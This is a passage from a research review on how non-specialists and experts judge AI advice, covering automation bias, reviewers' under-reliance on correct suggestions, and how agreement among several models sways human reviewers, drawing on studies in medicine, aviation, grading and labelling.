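
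Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, came closer to testing adjudication. They gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Three-quarters of the responses came from people using GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest from people using whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches. When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and did worse than those using their usual methods.

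Part of the loss came from what people told the models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. People also chose among the models' suggestions only slightly better than they would have at random. The models proposed an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, while people's final answers included an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were correct. A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, but about half the time the person left it out of their final answer.

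A little subject training may not be enough to detect AI errors reliably. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites a finding that medical trainees were 55% accurate at detecting false statements by AI, and 44% accurate in complex clinical cases.

### The cues people use instead

A reviewer who can't check an answer's content can still judge its appearance. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) treated an answer's density and number of references as signs of quality, "regardless of their credibility or relevance". They also sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness.

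References would help a reviewer judge which model is right if people opened them. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), only one of ten experts set out to check whether an AI system's citations were correct, and the others found bad ones by accident. If experts rarely check citations in their own field, a non-specialist who relies on the number of references probably doesn't know whether they are correct.

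Completeness can mislead in the same way. *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* compared ChatGPT's and doctors' answers to questions about inflammatory bowel disease. Patients and physicians both rated ChatGPT's answers as more complete. Patients also rated them slightly more accurate, but physicians rated the doctors' answers more accurate. The patients may have assumed that the fuller answers were more accurate.

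Length and readability did not help separate accurate AI answers from inaccurate ones in Shekar and colleagues' material. The accurate answers averaged 44 words and the inaccurate ones 40, and neither that difference nor the one in reading ease was statistically significant. People found both kinds about equally easy to understand, and easier than the doctors' answers. A reader who judged answers by how easy they were to understand would therefore have preferred GPT-3's to the doctors', but could not have told which of GPT-3's answers were accurate.

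A study of legal advice found a similar preference. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) gave people in the United Kingdom advice on traffic, planning and property problems, some written by a lawyer and some by an LLM. When people did not know the source, they were more willing to act on the LLM's advice, and a second experiment with 78 new participants replicated this result. In a third, 110 people could tell the two kinds of text apart better than chance, so the styles differed noticeably. The experiments did not measure whether the advice was correct, so they don't show that the preference misled anyone.

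Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, had 115 people judge 15 short medical exchanges with a chatbot, some worded confidently and some tentatively. The wording had little effect on trust, partly because people thought the chatbot sounded confident either way. If a chatbot nearly always sounds confident, its tone can't help a reviewer tell right answers from wrong ones. Some people rely on tone anyway. One of Bean and colleagues' participants justified a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

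The reviewer's confidence is an imperfect guide too. On MMLU, access to the model raised the average confidence of Bowman and colleagues' participants from 54% to 80% but their accuracy only from 57% to 75%, so they went from slightly underconfident to overconfident. Even when the four participants' combined confidence reached the maximum of 99%, their joint answer was right only 81% of the time.

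The most useful cue in these studies was inconsistency. Bowman and colleagues' participants learned to restart the conversation, ask about each option separately and watch for conflicting replies. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, 40 of the 72 rescues depended on contradictions or repeated probing. A reviewer can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject. This gives her reason to distrust the model, but it doesn't show which answer is right unless there are only two options. Checking for contradictions also misses errors that the model repeats consistently.

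### Where non-specialists do better

The QuALITY half of Bowman and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that ordinary people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. The questions were about an unfamiliar story, so participants could not answer from memory, but they had the text in front of them. They asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer, or searched the text for a distinctive word the model had used, and then read the passage themselves. They answered 77% of questions correctly, and 86% when the researchers pooled their answers and gave more weight to the confident ones. Recchia and colleagues found no link here between longer conversations and wrong answers. However, participants found the model less helpful on questions of interpretation, such as a story's message, where it tended to invent details.

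A reader can also check a summary by comparing it with the original. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they also saw criticisms written by a model.

The Leeds worker's main question belongs with these once she has the Acas page open, but her breach-of-contract question does not, because pages that look equally official give different time limits.

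People can spot some errors without consulting a source. Five of the 15 exchanges in Denecke and Gabarron's survey contained inaccurate advice, on problems such as heartburn, chest pain and a child's high fever. Depending on the exchange, 42% to 77% of participants rejected the advice and 11% to 36% accepted it. By the method that gave 54% for Shekar and colleagues' participants, with "neutral" counted as halfway between accepting and rejecting, these participants would pick the accurate answer about 78% of the time, well above the 63% in the first example.

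The two medical studies differ so much partly because of their material. Denecke and Gabarron used common complaints, which many adults know something about. They also had an AI system write inaccurate advice on purpose, and deliberate errors may be cruder than a model's unintended ones. They labelled the advice as accurate or inaccurate themselves, without a clinician. Another favourable result comes from *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), a brain-recording experiment in which 27 people separated false AI content from correct content with 84% accuracy over 120 trials.

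A large difference in quality is also easier to see than a particular mistake. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) had three doctors compare GPT-3.5's answers to 70 real questions about medicines with answers from a hospital's drug information service. The doctors had one, four and 23 years of experience, and did not know which source had written each answer. GPT-3.5 was much the weaker source, and the doctors agreed almost perfectly on which answer was better (0.94, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). They agreed much less on which answers contained factual errors (0.49). Even the least experienced doctor had medical training, so the result may not extend to lay people.

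A reviewer can choose the right answer without finding what is wrong with the other one. *FindTheFlaws* points out that most experiments on supervising AI record only the verdict. They count a reviewer as correct even if she picked the better answer for a bad reason, and the same reason may lead her to the wrong answer on the next item.

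## How do earlier beliefs and a model's suggestion sway the reviewer?

A reviewer can have everything she needs to settle a dispute and still rule wrongly because she saw one answer before the other or already held a view. In several experiments, people accepted a machine's wrong suggestion even though the evidence against it was on the same screen. In others, they rejected good advice and kept their first answer. Which mistake is more common seems to depend on whether the person already has an answer before seeing the suggestion, and on how much work it takes to check the suggestion.

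### How a suggestion changes a judgement

Anchoring affects where a judgement starts. A person who sees a value and thinks it is wrong tends to adjust from it, but often stops too soon. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people anchored more on AI output when they had less time to decide. Anchoring doesn't require special trust in machines, and a colleague's answer can have the same effect.

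Confirmation bias affects which evidence a reviewer looks for. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, notes that people with this bias may over-rely on a model whose output matches their beliefs and under-rely on one whose output contradicts them, especially if they are confident in their own judgement and know little about how the AI works. In a dispute between two models, this bias would favour whichever model's answer matches the reviewer's belief, and a reviewer with no prior belief can form one from the first suggestion she sees.

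A suggestion can also lead people to check less. Checking again feels like wasted work when a machine seems to have checked already, and usually it is. According to Romeo and Conti, an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera found that people are more likely to trust a system too much when its output is hard to verify or when it is usually accurate. People therefore learn not to check a system that rarely fails, which leaves them poorly prepared when it does fail.

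A person's own first answer is also an anchor, but it makes her less likely to accept the adviser's answer. She also knows her own reasons better than the adviser's. This may be why Berger and colleagues' participants, who answered before seeing any advice, were reluctant to switch. Seeing a machine make a mistake can add to this resistance. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people turn against an algorithm after watching it err, even when it outperforms humans overall.

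### Following wrong instructions and missing silent failures

Much of the early evidence comes from simulated flying. In the 1990s the psychologist Linda Skitka studied automation bias with Kathleen Mosier, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, distinguishes two errors the bias can cause. A person makes an error of commission when she follows a machine's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. She makes an error of omission when she fails to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it.

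Both errors can happen when models disagree. A reviewer makes an error of commission if she accepts the wrong model's answer. She makes an error of omission if she relies on a summary of the differences between two reports and misses an error that the summary left out. Omissions are also more likely on items where the models share an error, such as the 29 in Kohli's panel.

In Skitka's first experiment, 80 students each spent over an hour at a flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. Skitka told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Of the 100 events,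 the aid gave a correct prompt on 88, no prompt on six, and a wrong instruction on six.

| What the aid did | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt (88 events) | 83.0 right | 71.9 right |
| Silent (6 events) | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
| Wrong instruction (6 events) | 3.92 followed | No instruction to follow |
| All 100 events | 88.7 right | 83.7 right |

The aid improved the students' overall score but made them much worse at handling events that required them to act without it. They missed 41% of the events for which it gave no instruction, while students who had no aid missed 3%. They also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. Their total of 88.7 is almost exactly what they would have scored by following every instruction from the aid and doing nothing else.

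The students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by about as much. So a person can rely too much on a machine she considers fairly unreliable. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

A second experiment, with 144 students, compared people working alone with pairs in which both members were responsible for monitoring. Pairs followed as many wrong instructions from the aid and missed as many unannounced events as individuals did. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions also didn't help. When Skitka first explained the two kinds of error to them, students followed fewer wrong instructions (2.59 of six instead of 3.84) but missed just as many unannounced events.

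Someone who follows a computer's wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and believed the computer anyway. To find out which, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which both sources were impossible to overlook. A flight computer indicates that engine 1 is on fire, while the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, each stating how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

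The average choice was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). Some students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, but the group as a whole had no bias. When one source was more reliable, the great majority of choices followed it. A similar scenario about a car's warning system, with 69 students, also gave an average close to zero.

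Skitka concluded that people follow wrong instructions mainly because they don't look at the other evidence. If she is right, a reviewer who sees two conflicting answers side by side is less likely to accept a wrong one than a reviewer who checks a single suggestion, because the conflict gives the reviewer a reason to look further. But the scenarios also told students how reliable each source was, so they could simply pick the source with the higher number. A reviewer comparing chatbots rarely has that information.

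### Doctors who see a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of breast imaging findings that helps decide the patient's next step. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

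| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got over half of these cases wrong. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). When a wrong suggestion was too high, inexperienced radiologists followed it further than the other two groups did.

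If these rates hold across the 40 mammograms, inexperienced radiologists were right on about 62% of them, moderately experienced ones on 64% and very experienced ones on 71%. A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have been right on 70%. Only the very experienced group, which had five radiologists, did at least that well.

The size of the drop from 80% to 20% is hard to interpret because every mammogram came with a suggestion. Without unaided readings, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from correct suggestions helping and how much from wrong ones doing harm. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated. A real product that was wrong on 30% of cases might quickly lose doctors' trust.

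A smaller experiment did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to aneurysms that were not there. On the scans with these false markings, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable when working alone, but only seven when they saw the markings. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With so few readers at each level, the result for the very experienced group could depend heavily on who took part, but the pattern matches the one in mammography.

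The mistakes in these two experiments might come from anchoring, less checking, or a decision to defer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons radiology residents gave for changing their assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed a category, they said about equally often that they had overlooked a finding and that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. People can't always report accurately why they changed their minds. Still, the second pattern is a reason to be careful with confidence ratings, since a reviewer may become surer after seeing that a model agrees with her, without having looked at anything new.

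Language models give doctors reasons as well as a category, and doctors can choose whether to consult them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o that they were free to ignore. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

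Three other physicians, who didn't know which group each answer came from, graded the diagnostic reasoning. The group given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% and the group given flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

Those averages include three cases on which both groups saw the same advice. If both groups did equally well on these, the second group's leading diagnosis was right on about 62% of the three altered cases. By that estimate, these physicians resisted bad advice far more often than the radiologists did. They had other sources and some training, and they didn't have to look at the AI's recommendation. Any of these might explain the difference. The task might also explain it, because a written case gives the reader facts to compare with the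 proposed diagnosis. The trial doesn't show whether the training helped, since everyone had received it.

### When rejecting a suggestion takes more work

The reviewer who checks labels for a benchmark usually has no medical training, sees hundreds of items and has little reason to spend long on any of them. Beck and colleagues tested a task much closer to this work. They asked 2,784 people in the United States, recruited through an online platform, to check figures against companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables, each with a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves to control the errors.

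Beck and colleagues varied three things at random. Some people only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to type in the right one. For some, the first three suggestions were all correct, and for others they were all wrong. Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus if their accuracy was in the top 10%. The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

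People who had to type in the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong ones, as the researchers had predicted, and correct ones. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Accuracy was 68% in the group that had to enter corrections and 66% in the other, and the difference disappeared in a regression that allowed for other factors. The extra work made people more likely to accept suggestions, but no better or worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. In a project where most suggestions were right, the same change could raise accuracy, although a larger share of the remaining errors would be wrong suggestions that people had accepted.

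Neither of the other two changes, the quality of the first three suggestions and the bonus, had a clear effect. Beck and colleagues had expected three good or bad suggestions in a row to shape how people treated the rest, because in an earlier experiment people relied more on a system if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Three tables may be too few to form an impression, or people may have arrived with firm beliefs about AI. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been trying and been unable to do the harder items.

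The pattern of errors supports that last explanation. People caught 82% of errors such as a swapped digit, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts. On one table the AI's figure was right, but only 21% of people accepted it; recognizing that it was right required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Like the non-specialists in other experiments, they did well when they could check the answer against the page and badly when they needed to know the subject.

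A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those with more favourable views of AI missed more errors and were less accurate overall, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. More sceptical participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

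Beck and colleagues describe the sceptics as better reviewers, which is true for this set of tables, where the AI was wrong on four of the last seven. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sceptic catches 70% of wrong suggestions and mistakenly rejects 20% of right ones, while an enthusiast catches 60% and rejects 10%. On those seven tables, the sceptic would judge 74% of the suggestions correctly and the enthusiast 73%. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong, the sceptic would judge 79.5% correctly and the enthusiast 88.5%. Choosing reviewers for their scepticism would make sense only if the AI were wrong often enough, or if a missed error did much more harm than a needless correction.

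Everyone in the experiment saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how many of the missed errors people would have made without one. A person who had to find the figure herself might also have confused two years or misread the rules, but she would be less likely to make the same mistake as the AI. Beck and colleagues cite evidence that errors in machine-suggested labels are more systematic than the errors people make unaided. Two reviewers who saw the same suggestion may therefore agree because they share its error, so their agreement is weak evidence that the label is right.

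### The same wrong grade under two labels

In most of these experiments, it is hard to tell whether people deferred to a machine or would have deferred to anyone. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors*, separated the two by giving teachers a piece of student work with a wrong grade already on it and telling some that a fellow teacher had given the grade and others that an AI system had. They also randomly varied whether the grade was too harsh or too lenient. The teachers could then revise it.

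The participants were 1,339 working teachers across Greece, according to Silicon Canals, a technology news site. In the harsh version, the ticks on the page added up to eight points, but the grade was five. The teachers could find the error by adding up the marks, without looking anything up or making a difficult judgement.

Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's revised grade was from the objectively correct one. When the initial grade was harsh, this error was 22% larger if the teachers thought an AI had given that grade. When the initial grade was lenient, thinking it came from an AI made no detectable difference.

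The 22% is a relative figure. If teachers correcting a colleague's harsh grade ended up one point away from the right answer on average, those correcting an AI's would end up 1.22 points away. The one point would reflect anchoring, politeness towards a colleague or ordinary carelessness, and only the extra 0.22 would come from the AI label. Teachers treated lenient grades from the two sources alike, but they may not have fully corrected either.

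The harsh result is hard to reconcile with Skitka's conclusion that people who can see both sources show no bias towards the machine. The teachers could see everything they needed, and the label still changed what they did. This may be because Skitka's scenario described the conflict to the students and asked them to choose, while the teachers had to notice it themselves. Some of the teachers who thought an AI had given the grade may never have added up the marks, since people expect computers to get arithmetic right.

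Goulas and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on what teachers thought of the grader. Teachers who saw a harsh AI grade credited the algorithm with more ability and responsibility, and these perceptions accounted statistically for over half of the effect. A lenient AI didn't get the same credit. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Rigissa Megalokonomou of Monash University, one of the researchers, said in the business school's *AI blind spot*. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers could randomly assign the labels but not the teachers' opinions of the grader.

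If reviewers take strictness as a sign of competence, a reviewer who sees one LLM judge fail an answer and another pass it might side with the stricter judge before reading the answer. This is still a guess, because the teachers saw only one grade each.

According to Monash Business School, the teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade were younger teachers, those with postgraduate qualifications and those who described themselves as confident with technology. Beck and colleagues similarly found that annotators let more of the AI's errors stand if they were aged 18 to 34 or liked AI. Being comfortable with AI is therefore not a reliable sign that a reviewer will catch its errors.

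### Turning down advice that is right

All these experiments planted errors and counted how many of them people missed. That design can reveal over-reliance, but it gives people few chances to lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. Experiments with real AI systems, which are right more often, have produced different results.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) varied what professional radiologists could see when they assessed cases. The radiologists performed better when given contextual information that the AI lacked, but on average they did no better when given the AI's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and wrongly treating them as statistically independent of their own information.

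A numerical example illustrates the second mistake. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds that a patient has a disease, and the image alone moves her to 4 to 1 in favour. The AI examines the same image and also arrives at 4 to 1. If the two judgments were independent, she could multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. But if both judgments rest on the same shadow, the AI's result adds almost no information, and she should stay near 4 to 1, or 80%.

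Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found a similar waste of good advice among 50 physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine. Those who could use an LLM did not diagnose cases significantly better than those with conventional resources. The LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with conventional resources, so those who had access to it would have done much better by adopting its answers. Some may have rejected good advice, but others may never have received it, because the LLM gives a worse answer when a physician leaves out an important detail. Members of the public lost accuracy in the same way in Bean and colleagues' experiment.

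*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people and an AI did separately and together. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mostly on tasks that ended in a decision, as a reviewer's task does. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

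Over-reliance and under-reliance can lower accuracy equally, so a loss of this kind could come from either. The meta-analysis shows that neither problem is limited to one laboratory or profession, and that people are bad at recognizing when the AI's judgment is better than theirs.

### Which error to expect

Over-reliance is most prominent in the experiments where people saw the suggestion before giving an answer of their own. Under-reliance is clearest in Berger and colleagues' data, where people committed to an answer before seeing the advice. The tasks differed in many other ways, so the order of events can't explain the whole difference. Recchia and colleagues' participants also answered first, yet they moved a long way towards the model's answer, perhaps because most of them had started with little more than a guess. A first answer seems to make people resist advice, whether good or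 bad, only when they have some confidence in that answer.

Romeo and Conti summarise a 2012 systematic review of automation bias by Goddard and colleagues, which found that complex tasks, heavy workloads and time pressure increased people's reliance on the machine, while confidence in their own decisions reduced it. A general disposition to trust had the strongest influence. Nearly all the conditions for over-reliance apply to a labeller with a long queue of disputed items in an unfamiliar subject, whereas a specialist with one case and a firm opinion is more at risk of rejecting a correct suggestion.

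How often each error occurs also depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose a person disagrees with an AI on 100 yes-or-no questions and, matching the average rates in Berger and colleagues' study, rejects 66% of its correct advice and accepts 20% of its wrong advice. If the AI is right on 90 of the questions, she makes about 59 errors by rejecting its advice and two by accepting it. If it is right on only 20, she makes about 13 errors by rejecting its advice and 16 by accepting it. Experiments that plant many errors therefore make over-reliance look like the larger problem, even when people respond to advice in the same way. As models improve, rejecting correct advice will become the larger problem, unless the models' remaining errors are much more harmful.

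Expertise protects people from some errors. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their juniors on both mammograms and brain scans, and Goddard and colleagues' review also found that experience can reduce over-reliance but not remove it. An expert can quickly form her own view of an image and compare it with the suggestion, but she loses that advantage if she doesn't check. The Greek teachers knew how to add up marks, but those with postgraduate degrees corrected less of the AI's harsh error.

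Experience may even make omissions more likely. Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone than less experienced ones to miss events that the automation had not announced. People who have long worked with a system that rarely fails have good reason to stop watching it. A disagreement between two models prompts an expert to look and apply her knowledge, but when both give the same wrong answer, she may overlook a mistake she knows enough to catch.

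## What happens when a reviewer sees several models' answers together?

A reviewer who sees several models' answers side by side can tell whether the models agree. In most experiments, people followed advice more when the advisers agreed and less when they disagreed, whether or not the advice was right. Showing answers together therefore affected how often people accepted advice more than how well they judged it. The clearest exception was quiz players, who often knew enough to recognize the right answer once an AI had suggested it.

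### A second opinion that disagrees

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested the simplest case, in which people see an AI's recommendation and one other opinion. People recruited online decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative, and all of them saw the predictions of an AI that was right on 15. In the first experiment, with 428 people, three of the four groups also saw another crowd worker's judgement of each review. These workers agreed with the AI on about 77%, 51% or 30% of the reviews, depending on the group.

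People who saw second opinions accepted fewer of the AI's predictions, both wrong and right, and their accuracy did not change significantly. When the second opinion contradicted the AI on a review, the odds that a person followed the AI were 60% to 75% lower than without second opinions, and the drop was similar whether the AI was right or wrong.

A second experiment, with 516 people, used the same second opinions but told some participants that these came from another AI. The label made no significant difference. Two of the four groups that saw second opinions were significantly less accurate than people who saw only the AI's prediction.

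The median participant in the first experiment finished in 176 seconds. The 20 reviews came to at least 5,600 words, so reading them all in that time would have required a speed of more than 30 words a second. Most people must have skimmed or skipped the reviews, so they had little to go on except the advice. The results may describe a hurried labeller fairly well, but they are a poorer guide to a reviewer who reads the evidence.

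In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) gave 178 people the harder task of telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The study used 20 reviews on which two models disagreed. The first model was right on 12 and the second on the other eight. One group saw the first model's prediction, with the words that supported it highlighted. Another group also saw the second model's opposite prediction and its highlighted words. The group that saw both predictions accepted significantly fewer of the first model's wrong ones, but its accuracy was not significantly different from that of the group that saw only one.

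Reingold and colleagues conclude that dissent reduced over-reliance without reducing accuracy. But their result is also compatible with people trusting the first model less whether it was right or wrong. If they became 15 percentage points less likely to follow it on each of the 20 reviews, they would avoid 1.2 errors on the eight it got wrong and make 1.8 new errors on the 12 it got right. Their accuracy would fall by three percentage points, which could easily go undetected in a study with about 45 people in each group.

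Another group saw evidence for and against the prediction, both from the first model. They accepted more wrong predictions than people who saw the second model disagree. People seem to give contrary evidence more weight when another model uses it to reach the opposite verdict, although the experiment can't separate the effect of a second model from that of a second verdict.

Disagreement may also make people read more carefully. In *One vs. Many* (2024), Lee, Son and colleagues gave 252 people one or more passages that an LLM had written in answer to the same question. When the passages were inconsistent, people thought the AI was less capable but understood the information better. The gain in understanding was larger for people who read two passages than for those who read three.

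### Panels of one, three and five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba tested larger panels in an online study with 348 participants. In the main experiment, 260 of them received advice from one, three or five advisers. Each person made 50 yes-or-no predictions on one of three questions: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year in about 1994, whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, or whether a person at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. Participants answered, read the advisers' predictions and reasons one at a time, and answered again.

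The advisers were decision trees, not language models. A decision tree is a simple program that sorts cases by a series of tests on features such as age or education. Tsuchiya and Baba used only trees that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases (70%), and had GPT-4o turn the main reasons for each tree's answers into a short explanation.

Before seeing any advice, people were right 64% of the time. On the income task, final accuracy was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three advisers and 64% with one. The number of advisers made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and having five advisers instead of three did not improve accuracy on any task.

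These gains look smaller beside the 70% that anyone would have scored by copying one adviser throughout. People with three advisers beat that score on the income task, but the typical person fell short of it on the dating task. Following the majority of three advisers would have scored 78% if their errors had been independent, as in the jury theorem example, but the trees had all learned from the same 500 cases.

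Seeing whether the advisers agreed had a much larger effect on people's willingness to change their answers. The table shows the results for panels of three. The last column is the gap between how often people accepted correct and incorrect advice.

| Task and panel | Switched to a correct majority | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, unanimous | 90% | 21% | 11 points |
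| Income, split | 46% | 60% | 6 points |
| Reoffending, unanimous | 54% | 42% | −4 points |
| Reoffending, split | 31% | 75% | 6 points |
| Dating, unanimous | 59% | 32% | −9 points |
| Dating, split | 37% | 65% | 2 points |

On the income task, people who started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when all three advisers gave the same wrong answer. When one adviser agreed with them, they kept it 60% of the time, but they also became much less willing to accept correct advice. The gaps are all small and some are negative, so neither kind of panel helped people much in telling good advice from bad. These estimates are rough because some participants had only a few cases of each kind.

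If the worker in Leeds asked three chatbots that had learned the old time limit, they would all give her a wrong deadline in January. Even if she half-remembered that the law had changed, their agreement would probably persuade her that she was mistaken.

With five advisers, people who disagreed with the majority switched to its answer about as follows.

| Task | One adviser | Five to none | Four to one | Three to two |
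|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54% | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 33% | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 43% | 65% | 42% | 28% |

A single dissenter significantly reduced switching on the reoffending and dating tasks, but not on the income task. Accuracy still rose on all three tasks after people saw a four-to-one split, but did not change significantly on any of them after a three-to-two split.

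People gave a three-to-two majority less weight than a single adviser. If the advisers were equally accurate and their errors were independent, the majority and the single adviser should count the same, because two of the majority's votes cancel the two dissenting ones. In practice, a close split also suggests that the case is hard. Kohli's panel of LLM judges was wrong on about half of its five-to-four votes, so hesitating over a narrow majority can be sensible, although it leaves the reviewer with no better answer than she started with.

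Unanimity also made people more confident. On the income task, their average confidence on a scale from 0 to 6 rose from 4.16 to 4.59 when all five advisers agreed. When the panel split three to two, average confidence fell from 3.79 to 3.17.

### Conformity or sensible counting?

People can follow a majority for social reasons, as in Solomon Asch's experiments. According to Tsuchiya and Baba, Asch's participants went along with an obviously wrong group on an average of 37% of trials. Psychologists distinguish normative conformity, in which people want to fit in, from informational conformity, in which they take the group's agreement as evidence. Informational conformity seems more likely with machines, since people don't have to face a machine after disagreeing with it.

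Tsuchiya and Baba argue that both kinds occurred. One participant wrote that "repeated similar opinions felt pressuring", while another described changing an answer after thinking in terms of majority voting. But the evidence for social pressure is weak. Participants rated the pressure they felt at only 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, about the same with a panel as with one adviser. Of 18 correlations between people's willingness to switch and either the pressure they felt or how intelligent they thought the AI was, three were statistically significant, when about one would be expected by chance.

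To make the advisers seem more human, the researchers also gave 88 new participants panels of three advisers with faces, names and a conversational style. These features had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often people followed the panel.

Following unanimous advice more often than split advice can also be good judgement, because in this experiment, as in most real ones, unanimous advice was right more often. To show that people give agreement too much weight, an experimenter has to make agreement uninformative.

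### Agreement that carries no information

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria who had experience buying or assessing used cars to judge whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. Three car experts had determined the correct answers. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car once from its photographs, once from its specifications and once from both together. Every participant saw the combined assessment as the AI's overall recommendation, and half also saw the two partial assessments.

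Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the overall recommendation was right 75% of the time, both when the partial assessments agreed and when they disagreed. Agreement was therefore no reason to trust the recommendation more.

| | Partial assessments hidden | Partial assessments shown |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments agree: accepted a correct recommendation | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Assessments agree: overrode a wrong recommendation | 37.5% | 25.0% |
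| Assessments disagree: accepted a correct recommendation | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Assessments disagree: overrode a wrong recommendation | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Showing people the partial assessments made them accept more recommendations, both right and wrong, when the assessments agreed, but changed almost nothing when the assessments disagreed. The figures for wrong recommendations come from only eight cars of each kind, so they are less certain than the others.

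On the cars where the assessments agreed, accuracy rose by 3.8 percentage points because the AI was right on three cars out of four, even though people missed more of its errors. If people responded the same way to a less accurate AI, showing agreement would lower accuracy when the AI was right on fewer than about 58% of the cars.

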